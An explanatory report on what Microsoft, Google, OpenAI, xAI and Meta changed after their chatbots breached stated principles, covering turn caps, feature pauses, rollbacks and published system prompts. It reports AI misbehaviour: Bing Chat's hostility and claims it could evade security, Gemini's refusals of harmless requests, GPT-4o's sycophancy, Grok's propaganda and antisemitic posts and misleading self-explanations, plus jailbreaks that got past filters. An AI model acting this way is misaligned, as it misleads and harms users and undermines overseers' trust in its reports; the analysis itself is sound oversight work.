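# What AI companies changed after their chatbots broke their published principles

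## The five cases and the places where a company can intervene

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, run on large language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text to produce plausible text. Companies that sell chatbots have often told the public how they want them to behave, some in a few abstract nouns and others in long documents with examples of good and bad answers.

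Between February 2023 and August 2025, five companies had to explain why a chatbot, or their internal rules for it, had violated their stated principles. Microsoft's Bing Chat sent hostile messages to users. Google's Gemini generated inaccurate images of people. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users. xAI's Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball. Meta's internal standards turned out to let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

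The five companies announced very different remedies. Microsoft capped the length of conversations, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, OpenAI restored an older version of its model, xAI published the instructions it gives to Grok, and Meta deleted passages from its standards. Most of these announcements did not describe a change to the model itself, which is probably what people assume when they hear that a company has fixed its chatbot.

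### How firm the promises were

It is hard to say what would repair a breach of a promise that was never specific, so the wording of each principle matters.

Microsoft adopted six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The company also wrote a Responsible AI Standard to turn them into guidance for engineers. The principles themselves promise the public little that is specific. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* reports that in February 2023 Bing Chat, a search assistant, called one user an "enemy" and asked that person to stop talking to it, and in another conversation described itself as perfect and never wrong. "Reliability and safety" covers this behavior only if read broadly. Microsoft's *The new Bing*, a guide to the product's safeguards dated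 April 2023, two months after the hostile messages, says explicitly that the company developed Bing Chat in line with the principles.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the company's principles as "concrete standards" that would govern research and products, according to Digital Watch's *Google outlines AI principles*. The wording of Google's *AI Principles* is softer. The company undertakes to "strive" to make accurate information available and to "seek to avoid" unjust impacts on people, particularly those related to race, ethnicity and similar characteristics. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) calls the principles "objectives", which seems the fairer name. The Gemini images of February 2024 also show how two soft objectives can collide, because an effort to avoid one kind of unfairness produced inaccurate pictures. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior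 vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as particular historical settings.

OpenAI's principle is the most exact of the five. Its *Model Spec* (2025) is a long public description of how the company intends its models to behave, and the version of 11 April 2025 was two weeks old when the flattering update went out. The section headed "Don't be sycophantic" covers flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In one of its examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that ignores the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables, and a reply that only praises the haiku counts as a violation.

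Two qualifications weaken the rule against sycophancy a little. First, OpenAI assigns a level of authority to every instruction in the Model Spec. Nobody outside the company can override a platform-level rule, but a user or developer can explicitly override a user-level default, and the section on sycophancy is at user level. Someone who wants only praise can presumably ask for it, though that does not excuse an update that made praise the default. Second, OpenAI admits in the same document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. OpenAI accepted in its account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the Model Spec explicitly discourages what the update did, which included validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

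xAI offered much less. On 14 May 2025 someone changed the instructions of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, and the account began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about violence against white South Africans. The company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, called this an "unauthorized modification" that had violated "xAI's internal policies and core values". It pointed to no published rule. Elon Musk, who owns the company, had pitched Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to its rivals, as Newsday (2025) recalled, but that is a slogan. An outsider cannot hold an answer up against it and say whether the answer passes.

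In Meta's case, the written rules contradict the stated principle. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. The Reuters text, carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, quotes passages that allowed a chatbot to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that those passages were erroneous and that Meta's policies prohibit content that sexualizes children and sexualized role play between adults and minors. The firm principle therefore comes from a spokesman responding to a leak, while the only rulebook available permitted what he said Meta prohibits. Stone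 also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban inconsistently, so "breach" describes the conversations better than it describes the document.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a model passes information through layers of connected nodes, and that a weight is the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

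Training has two main stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model responds. OpenAI describes doing this in two steps. It first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then has the model write responses to a prompt, scores them, and updates the weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The score combines reward signals for whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users.

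A published principle affects a model's weights only through the example answers and scores used in training, where other aims can outweigh it. OpenAI believes something like this happened in April 2025, when it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The result is the model's trained behaviour, meaning what it tends to do because of its weights, before anyone adds an instruction or a filter. Users encounter this behaviour only through a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

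According to Microsoft, each time a user writes a message, Bing Chat sends the model that message, the recent conversation history, the top search results, and the company's standing instructions. Microsoft calls these instructions the metaprompt, while most companies call them the system prompt. One sample line is "communicate in the user's language of choice". The model uses all of this to compose its reply. Because the input changes as a conversation grows, the model's answers can drift even though its weights stay the same.

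Filters work alongside the model. Bing uses classifiers, which are separate models that sort text into categories, to check both what users type and what the chatbot generates. If a classifier flags something, the system can withhold the reply, steer the user to another topic, or fall back on ordinary search. The company also sets usage limits, such as how many turns a session can have (a turn is one message and its reply) or which functions are switched on. Deployed behaviour is what users get from the whole system, including the model, filters and usage limits.

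### What a change at each point can do

Retraining has the broadest effect because new weights change what the model tends to do in every conversation, including those that nobody thought to test. This breadth makes retraining both attractive and risky. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have made GPT-4o sycophantic when combined. Retraining is also the slowest option. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year, each with new post-training.

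Engineers can't easily remove one unwanted behavior from a model without affecting others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that current algorithms for making a model "unlearn" something can be fragile and can damage other abilities. The practical option is a rollback, in which the company replaces the new version with an earlier one. This took OpenAI about 24 hours. A rollback changes the weights that serve users but involves no new training, and any faults in the earlier version return with it.

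Changing the system prompt is much faster. Someone altered Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and users soon saw the results. The off-topic replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had restored the previous version of the prompt. OpenAI also edited ChatGPT's system prompt in April, late on a Sunday night, before it began the rollback on Monday. "A single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people," Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. One person can therefore also cause a problem by adding a sentence, and correcting a prompt does not fix other products that run the same model under different instructions.

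A filter catches particular requests or answers without changing the model's tendencies. A company can switch a working classifier on or off at will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. People can sometimes get round safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A classifier can look for sexual content in a conversation with a child, but it is much less obvious what it should look for in flattery, where each sentence may be harmless and the fault lies in what the reply leaves out.

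Usage limits restrict which conversations users can have. On 17 February 2023 Microsoft capped Bing Chat at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could "confuse" the underlying model, so after the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic with a cleared history. Such a cap takes effect immediately and is easy to lift. Microsoft raised the daily limit from 50 to 60 and then to 100 in about a week (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023). Google's pause was also a usage limit. Raghavan said that Google had "turned the image generation of people off", but did not describe the mechanism. Such a pause prevents inaccurate pictures of Roman senators, for example, but users can't find out whether the model can now draw them accurately.

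A company can also intervene at two points outside the system. The first is its release rules, which govern who must approve a new model or prompt and on what evidence. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the metrics look good. xAI promised checks to stop employees from modifying Grok's prompt without review. Such rules don't change the model already in service. They take effect at the next release, if staff apply them, and a company can waive them without any user noticing. A study of earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that companies had kept them unevenly.

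The other place a company can intervene is its policy documents. Meta's standards define what its staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train its AI products, so deleting a passage could eventually affect example answers, scores, prompts or filters, or none of them. A deletion is also quick to make and to reverse, and Meta declined to give Reuters the revised text. The Decoder later reported a separate update to block the chatbots' conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romantic subjects. That update is a change to the product and should not be counted as an effect of the deletion.

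| Case | Stated principle | Breach | Announced remedy | Part of the system it touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Chat, February 2023 | Six general headings, including "reliability and safety" | Replies that called a user an enemy and the chatbot perfect | Cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day | Usage limits |
| Google's Gemini images, February 2024 | "Strive" for accurate information; "seek to avoid" unjust impacts | Inaccurate or offensive images of people; refusals of harmless requests | Pause on images of people while Google worked on a better version | Usage limits (one function switched off) |
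| OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025 | An explicit default against sycophancy in the Model Spec | An update that flattered users and validated doubts and anger | Edited system prompt, rollback, new release rules | System prompt; weights in service (an older set); release rules |
| xAI's Grok, May 2025 | "Internal policies and core values", with no published rule cited | Remarks about "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions | Publication of system prompts; review of prompt changes | Public documents and release rules; xAI also restored the prompt itself |
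| Meta's AI chatbots, August 2025 | A ban on sexualized content and role play involving minors, as stated by a spokesman | Standards that permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children; inconsistent enforcement of the ban | Deletion of the passages | Policy document |

Only one row involves a change to the model's weights, and in that case the company went back to old ones. xAI repaired Grok by restoring its prompt, which ended the strange replies. It presented the published prompts and the review rule as reforms, but their worth depends on what happens the next time somebody wants to change Grok's instructions.

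### Four questions for every remedy

The word "fixed" runs together several claims that need different evidence. It helps to ask of each remedy:

1. Did the weights change?
2. Did deployed behaviour change?
3. Did the change last?
4. Has anyone outside the company checked it?

Only the company can directly observe whether the weights changed, because the public cannot inspect the exact version in service in any of the five cases. If the weights did change, it also matters whether the change came from new training or a return to an older version, because the consequences differ.

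Deployed behaviour is much easier to observe. Anyone with an account can put the same questions to a chatbot before and after a remedy, if they think to start before the remedy. But the record can disappear. Many of Grok's replies from May 2025 were deleted, which was sensible for the sake of X's readers but made the replies harder to count.

Whether a fix lasts depends partly on where the company makes it, and Grok is a cautionary example. Czopek lists incidents in February, May and July 2025, each after a change to the chatbot's instructions. In February, an xAI engineer said the company had reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out. As far as anyone knows, that was true, but the reversal did not prevent the May incident.

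The evidence is weakest on outside checking. Three months after OpenAI's rollback, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former chief technologists and technology advisers to US government agencies, found that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI is not unusual in this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised external audits even for the formal safety frameworks in which companies say how they will manage the most severe risks.

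New answers from a chatbot do not show that the company has retrained the model, although people tend to treat the first two questions as one. In May 2025, Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received a reply about white genocide. By the next day such replies appeared to have stopped. Grok's answers had changed dramatically twice within about two days, and xAI said the cause was its prompt. Nothing suggests that anyone changed the model's weights. That July, users noticed a smaller shift, to the right, in Grok's political answers, and Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, traced it for Fortune (2025) to a new system prompt.

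A chatbot's answer depends on the weights, the system prompt, the conversation so far, any search results and the filters, and a change in any of these can change what the user reads. Chance can also change it, since chatbots normally vary their wording from one attempt to the next. Golbeck expected that variety from Grok, but it kept making nearly identical points, so she inferred that someone had "hard-coded" the response. xAI's statement later supported her inference, but the replies alone could not have proved it, because a model can also pick up repetitive habits in training.

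To show that the weights had changed, a tester would have to hold everything else constant, including the instructions, the conversation and the filters, and repeat the test enough times to average out chance. Outsiders can seldom do this. Using the interface that lets software developers reach a model without the consumer product may not solve the problem, because OpenAI states in the Model Spec that it may insert system messages there as well, and that developers may not know about them.

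Asking the chatbot does not help either. After Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, a statement from its account attributed them to "an earlier model iteration". This may have been true, but a chatbot's reply about its own version comes from the same weights, prompt and filters as the posts it is meant to explain.

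## Service records: Microsoft's turn limits and Google's pause on images of people

Turn limits and switched-off functions are easy for outsiders to follow because anyone with an account runs into them. Microsoft changed the limits on Bing Chat about ten times between February 2023 and April 2024 and usually announced the new numbers, so most of the changes can be dated. Google paused image generation of people and reportedly resumed it half a year later. Both histories make it fairly clear what users could do at a given time, but much less clear whether the chatbots themselves had changed by the time the companies eased the restrictions.

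### Bing Chat before the cap

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers in early February 2023 and did not limit the length of conversations. Some testers talked to it for two hours at a time. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of its odder replies, reports that the chatbot declared its love for a New York Times reporter and told him that he and his spouse did not love each other. In another conversation, it claimed that it could bypass people's security and privacy without their noticing.

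On 15 February, in a mostly positive post about the first week of testing, Microsoft reported that 71 percent of testers had given the AI's answers a thumbs up. It also reported problems in sessions of 15 or more questions, and suspected two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model tended to take on the user's tone, which could produce "a style we didn't intend".

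Both explanations fit the way Bing Chat works. With each message, the model receives the conversation history, including its own earlier replies, so one sulky answer becomes part of the input for the next. If a user keeps pressing, the conversation will probably get worse with every turn. Neither explanation predicts much trouble in a fresh session, unless the user starts out hostile.

Microsoft did not seem alarmed by the problem of tone, which it thought took so much prompting that most testers would never encounter it. It was considering two modest fixes: a way to clear the conversation and start again, and finer control over the chatbot's tone. Fortune (2023) also listed both among the features Microsoft was testing. Microsoft imposed the cap on turns two days after its post.

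Microsoft had found that replies started to go wrong at around 15 questions, so a cap of five turns left a wide margin. The company defended the cap by saying that the "vast majority" of testers found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1 percent figure is less informative than it looks, because each turn contains two messages. Fifty messages may therefore mean 25 turns, in which case the figure leaves out every conversation that ended between the 5th turn and the 25th. The number of conversations that went past the 15th question would be more useful, but Microsoft did not give it.

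The following Tuesday Microsoft said the cap was a response to "a handful of cases" and that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate sessions. That explanation fits poorly with the testing Microsoft describes in its April 2023 guide. Red-teaming (testing that deliberately tries to make a system produce forbidden output) of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing Chat, began in late summer 2022. A second team then red-teamed the finished chat product in "numerous rounds" before the preview opened. Either the testers rarely continued a conversation past 15 questions, or they did and nobody considered the results serious.

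Microsoft defended itself by saying it had opened a preview to find unusual uses. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said in WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* that this was not a responsible way to release a product that would interact with so many people.

### From five turns to thirty

Many testers wanted their long conversations back, and Microsoft soon began raising the limits. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports that the first increase, to 6 turns per conversation and 60 a day, came on the Tuesday after the cap. Microsoft raised the limits again that Friday and stopped counting ordinary searches against the daily total.

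Some of the later increases were so small that Microsoft barely mentioned them. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* relied on users' reports because Microsoft had published no press release or blog post. An executive announced others on Twitter. When the limit rose to 15 turns, Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* remarked that the increases could be a weekly story. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported a limit of 20 turns by the end of March. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported the June increase to 30 turns, the highest limit Microsoft announced for consumers.

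Microsoft removed the daily limit first. In January 2024 a user asked Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president, whether the free version of Copilot, formerly Bing Chat, still had one. He said it did not, though the company watched for "scraping and other inauthentic behavior". The Polish technology site CentrumXP (2024) reproduced the exchange, and MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* confirmed that the message about reaching the limit no longer appeared. In April Microsoft (2024) removed the limits on the number and length of conversations for businesses that paid for Copilot for Microsoft 365.

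| Date | Turns per session | Turns per day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, February 2023 | No limit | No limit | Windows Central |
| 17 February 2023 | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| 21 February 2023 | 6 | 60 | Tom's Hardware |
| 24 February 2023 | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| Early March 2023 | 8 | No change reported | Neowin |
| 8 March 2023 | 10 | 120 | Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft, on Twitter |
| Later in March 2023 | 15 | 150 | Windows Central |
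| By 31 March 2023 | 20 | 200 | Tech Newsday |
| About 1 June 2023 | 30 | 300 | Windows Central |
| 16 January 2024 | No change reported | No limit (free Copilot) | CentrumXP |
| 2 April 2024 | No limit (business customers) | No limit (business customers) | Microsoft |

For consumers, the limit on session length has no clear end date. It was still in Microsoft's guide to Copilot in February 2024. The current guide (Microsoft, 2026) lists neither a turn limit nor the problem with long conversations that the limit was meant to solve. The remaining measure for long sessions is a reminder to consider taking a break, which Copilot may show to people who have been talking to it continuously for an extended period. The reminder is meant to help the user and does not change the model's input.

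### What else Microsoft changed along the way

If Microsoft had only raised the turn limit, the same kinds of conversations should have returned once chats could run as long as before. Microsoft said it was also changing other things, but how much it committed to varies a lot between statements.

Microsoft changed something besides the turn limit within days of introducing it. *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about 'feelings'*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Standard, describes the chatbot ending a conversation with a polite apology when the reporter asked about feelings. When the reporter then asked, "Did I say something wrong?", it gave several blank replies. The five-turn limit doesn't explain this, because the chatbot stopped before the fifth turn. The blanks look like the work of a filter that withheld the replies. The apology could equally have come from a filter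 or from a new line in the system prompt. Microsoft told Bloomberg only that it would "continue to tune our techniques and limits".

On 24 February, Neowin reported, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, announced a new set of instructions for the chatbot called "Prompt v96". It would change the chatbot's tone of voice and relax some constraints, and he said it had to be in place before Microsoft could raise the number of turns. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat AI v96 Live* (2023) dates the full release to 28 February and lists the claimed benefits as fewer unexplained refusals and fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). By 8 March, Microsoft had raised the session limit from 6 turns to 8 and then to 10.

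Microsoft also acted on its idea of giving users control over tone. In its release notes, it introduced a switch with three settings, from "Precise" for short answers close to a search result to "Creative" for longer, more descriptive ones, and a counter showing how many turns users had left. In April, Parakhin began to ship Prompt v98 as Microsoft loosened restrictions that had annoyed users in February. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Upgrade v98 Rolling Out Reducing Refusals & Disengagements* (2023) describes a two-stage release, first to reduce refusals to create things such as computer code and then to make the chatbot end conversations less often.

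All of this is good evidence that Bing Chat's deployed behaviour changed through its instructions, but the evidence about its weights is much weaker. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes the post raising the limit to 6, in which Microsoft promised more news "as we continue to make improvements in the model". The company did not say what the improvements were, and "the model" could easily mean the whole chatbot. When the limit went to 10, Mehdi, a corporate vice president, credited "steady progress with quality of experience", according to Digital Trends (2023), but that phrase could refer to almost anything.

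Microsoft removed the limits for business customers in the same announcement that gave them priority access to GPT-4 Turbo, a newer OpenAI model. It presented this as a benefit for people who want faster and more comprehensive answers. It did not mention the confusion of February 2023 or claim that the newer model was free of it.

Two months earlier, Microsoft's guide still treated the problem as unsolved. The February 2024 edition says that in very long sessions, replies can become repetitive, unhelpful or out of keeping with the intended tone (Microsoft, 2024). It calls this "conversational drift", gives the turn limit as Microsoft's response, and adds that the company continues "to evaluate additional approaches". The passage is nearly word for word the same as in the April 2023 edition, so perhaps nobody had revised it. Still, the guide was the obvious place to mention it if Microsoft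 had retrained the model to stay on track in long conversations.

Microsoft could have checked whether the tendency had gone. The April 2023 guide describes a way of measuring harm at scale. Staff wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, a second chatbot played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the transcripts under guidelines that staff refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones. Microsoft says it updated these measurements each time the product changed. This method looks capable of producing a table of off-tone replies at 5, 10, 20 and 30 turns, which would have settled most of the question. But the examples Microsoft gives of what it measured are jailbreaks (tricks that get a chatbot to ignore its rules), harmful content and claims that the search results don't support. It doesn't list tone, and the description includes no scores.

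### How a cap can cut complaints without changing the model

A turn limit prevents long conversations but doesn't change what the model would write in them.

The rate of hostile replies that users see is the chance of a hostile reply at each turn, averaged over all turns and weighted by the share of replies given at each turn. The model's weights, instructions and filters determine the chance at each turn. A cap of 5 turns eliminates replies after the fifth turn but doesn't change the chance that a reply at any given turn is hostile.

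Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 reply in 100,000 is hostile up to the 14th turn and 1 in 100 from the 15th turn on, and that 2 percent of all replies come that late. Users would see about 21 hostile replies in every 100,000. A cap of 5 turns would reduce that to 1, a fall of 95 percent, without any change to the model. If the company later lifts the cap and the chance of a hostile reply at each turn is still the same, the rate will return to about 21 in 100,000.

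A reasonable defense of Microsoft is that if a long history sends the model astray, clearing that history removes the cause of the failure rather than just hiding it. If the search assistant never gets into a 20-turn argument, then in practice users won't see it argue. The cap kept nearly all users out of the conditions in which the failure appeared, from the day Microsoft announced it. The company also claimed no more than this in its guide, which refers to "limiting" drift.

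This argument is strong for as long as the cap stays low.

 

A cap of 20 or 30 turns lets conversations run well past the 15 questions at which Microsoft first saw trouble. In June 2023, Microsoft also let users resume old conversations that had hit the previous limit, with the history that the cap had once cleared.

By September 2023, the company seems to have stopped thinking of the cap as a safety measure. When users asked for 40 or 50 turns, Parakhin replied, "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously" (reproduced in OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30*, 2023). He called the limit mostly a way to slow down bots and a reminder to start afresh when the topic changes. "Nobody" must be an exaggeration, since users were asking for a higher limit. But if few people had conversations that long, the lack of a new scandal is weak evidence that the model had become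 better at handling them.

Hostile replies reappeared a year after the first ones. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Copilot had accused a user of lying and written, "Please, don't contact me again." Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, shared an exchange in which Copilot gave mixed messages about suicide. Microsoft blamed prompts that users had deliberately crafted to get past its safety systems, and it strengthened its filters to detect and block them. These exchanges show that limiting the length of conversations did not stop users who knew how to provoke such replies, but they don't prove that the old tendency had survived, since the product had changed so much in the meantime.

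### Google's two causes and one switch

Google turned off Gemini's feature for generating images of people in February 2024, three weeks after launching it. The feature used an image model called Imagen 2. Raghavan said it failed both because Google had misjudged the tuning meant to show a range of people and because the model had, over time, become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests altogether.

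"Tuned" could mean that Google trained the model further on chosen examples, which changes the weights, or that something in the product rewrote each request before it reached the image model, adding details the user had not asked for. Microsoft rewrites requests this way in Designer, its image tool. It calls the technique "prompt enrichment" and lists it among its measures against images that show too many or too few people of some group. Raghavan does not say which method Google used. Engineers can correct a rewriting step in an afternoon, but a fault in the weights needs new training.

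Raghavan's remark that the model grew more cautious "over time" also leaves unclear whether this happened before or after the launch. If it happened after, somebody must have changed the weights, the instructions or the filters during those three weeks, because a model with fixed weights does not become more cautious by itself. If it happened during development, Google released the feature with the fault already in it.

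The pause stopped the inaccurate pictures completely, but it did not fix the wrongful refusals. It extended them to every user, so nobody could get a picture of "a white veterinarian with a dog", Raghavan's example of a request Gemini should fulfil. It also stopped the pictures of people that Gemini had been drawing correctly. Switching off a whole function is a blunt remedy, but other companies have found it useful too. Meta, for example, paused teenagers' access to its AI characters.

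In his post, Raghavan candidly called the results "embarrassing and wrong" and declined to promise that Gemini would never produce such images again. He did promise that Google would improve the feature significantly, including through "extensive testing", before turning it back on. He named no date, no standard that the feature had to meet and no plan to publish the test results.

Raghavan's examples could still be used as a test. A tester could ask for people in general and check for variety, ask for a person of a stated ethnicity and check that Gemini complies, and ask for a scene from a particular culture or period and check that the people fit it. Repeating each request many times would give a failure rate for each problem he described. Measuring a change would also require rates from before the pause, which nobody outside Google could collect once the feature was off.

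Sundar Pichai also wrote a memo to Google's staff about the episode, promising improvements to launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming. The promises are sensible, since a few requests for historical scenes would have exposed the failure. Because they are release rules, the public can judge them only by what Google launches next.

### Whether a new image model corrects the old one

Google reportedly restored images of people in August 2024 with a new image model, Imagen 3. Unlike Microsoft's increases to its turn limits, this change replaced part of the system that had failed. Google may have fixed the weights, but the replacement alone doesn't prove it.

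The distinction between repairing a model and replacing it hardly matters to someone who only wants a picture. If Gemini now draws a medieval court sensibly, the complaint is settled, and objecting that a different model drew it would be pedantic. Companies replace their models all the time, and requiring them to repair each old one first would help nobody.

But a replacement fixes a fault only if it replaces the faulty part. Raghavan blamed the tuning that Google applied when it built the feature in Gemini, not Imagen 2's ability to draw historical figures, and he took care to distinguish the Gemini app from the company's "underlying AI models". If he was right, Google could have fixed the fault by changing the tuning and keeping Imagen 2. It could also have switched to Imagen 3, kept the tuning and produced the same errors in higher-quality pictures. We therefore can't tell much about the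 repair from the change of model without knowing what happened to the tuning.

It is also unclear why Microsoft ended its limits for business customers. Microsoft lifted a restriction when it introduced GPT-4 Turbo, and Google did so when it introduced Imagen 3. In each case, the newer model may have made the restriction unnecessary, the company may have changed the instructions or filters, or it may have decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. On the day the restriction ended, a user could not have told which of these had happened.

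### Dates and causes

Service records are most useful for showing what was available, and they can also show changes that a company never meant to announce. In early March 2023, Bing Chat's session limit fell from 8 turns back to 6, and users could see the change before they had any explanation for it. Digital Trends reported that Parakhin called it a "regression", an accidental return to an earlier state.

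Users can also notice when an announced change has not reached them. Six weeks after Microsoft said it was removing the limits for business customers, Zhamatix (2024), in *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*, complained on a Microsoft forum that Copilot was still cutting off conversations at work. Another user believed the company had only begun removing the limit of 30. Two forum posts are weak evidence, and Zhamatix may have been using a part of the product the change had not yet reached. Still, the posts are a reason to treat the date of an announcement as the earliest possible date of a change.

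It is nearly as easy to establish how long a restriction lasted and whether the company reversed it. Bing Chat's strictest cap lasted four days, and Google's pause lasted about six months. But the length of a restriction is a poor measure of how much work the company did during it. Google may have spent those months rebuilding the feature, or waiting for a model it was going to release anyway.

The causes of any change in the chatbots' behavior are harder to establish. Microsoft wrote in April 2023 that it was making changes to Bing Chat daily. A tester who found it calmer at the end of March than in mid-February would have been comparing two versions that differed in their turn limits, instructions, tone settings, probably their filters and possibly their weights. The testers had changed too, because the most notorious conversations came from people who set out to see how far the chatbot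 would go, and that novelty wore off. Gemini showed no gradual change to follow, because it generated no images of people for half a year.

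## Published instructions compared with the running chatbot: xAI's system prompts

After Grok's failure in May 2025, xAI promised to publish the chatbot's instructions, which neither Microsoft nor Google had offered to do. A dated history of a system prompt should make causes easier to trace, because anyone can check whether the company changed the wording around the time the answers changed. This works only if the published wording matches what the chatbot is running on, and within eight weeks the two differed.

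### The May incident and the three promises

On 14 May 2025, the Grok account on X answered unrelated questions with replies about "white genocide". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of these questions, including how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC reproduced the replies and asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to promote the idea. Grok denied it. xAI soon admitted that an unauthorized change to the prompt had directed the account to give a specific response on a political topic.

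The best-known text of that instruction was recited by Grok itself. It directed the chatbot to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect it in replies "even if the query is unrelated". This would explain Grok's behavior very well, but *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warns that Grok may have made the text up. The essay also mentions a suggestion that the command reached the model through some peripheral tool, in which case publishing the prompt would not reveal it.

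xAI made three promises. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and where each saved change carries a date, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, since whoever made the May change had got round the existing review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

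xAI had already had this problem once. In February an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, explained that the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, dates this incident to February 2024, but that must be a slip. The institute's own link leads to a Fortune article of 24 February 2025, and Czopek dates Babuschkin's posts to the day before. The two unauthorized changes were therefore less than three months apart, which makes the promise of stricter review look overdue.

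### What a published template leaves out

The files on GitHub are templates. When a user sends a message, software checks the conditions in the template and fills in the blanks. In the Grok 3 template that the AI Futures Project reproduces, the line about searching the web and X appears only if a setting called "disable_search" is off, and the lines about remembering earlier conversations appear only if "enable_memory" is on. Someone reading the file therefore can't tell which of these lines apply to a particular user.

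The model also receives material that xAI could not reasonably include in a public file, such as details of the user's past conversations if memory is on and, on X, the post it is answering and perhaps others in the thread. Answers can therefore differ greatly between users, or change over time, even when the template stays the same.

The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025, before xAI published its system prompts, in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that the company was using other controls, such as further training, but new search results or chance could also explain the different answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about these other controls.

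### July 2025: the wrong text to read

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend, the company added instructions to the public prompt for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Czopek credits a Verge article of 7 July with reporting these lines. Up to that point, publishing the prompt had worked as intended, because a journalist had read and reported the new instructions before the worst replies appeared.

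Those replies came on 8 July. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with Jewish people, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It repeated offensive stereotypes about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Neo-Nazi accounts also goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line the same day, and by the afternoon the account appeared to have stopped giving text answers. NPR inferred that the weekend's instructions had led to the posts.

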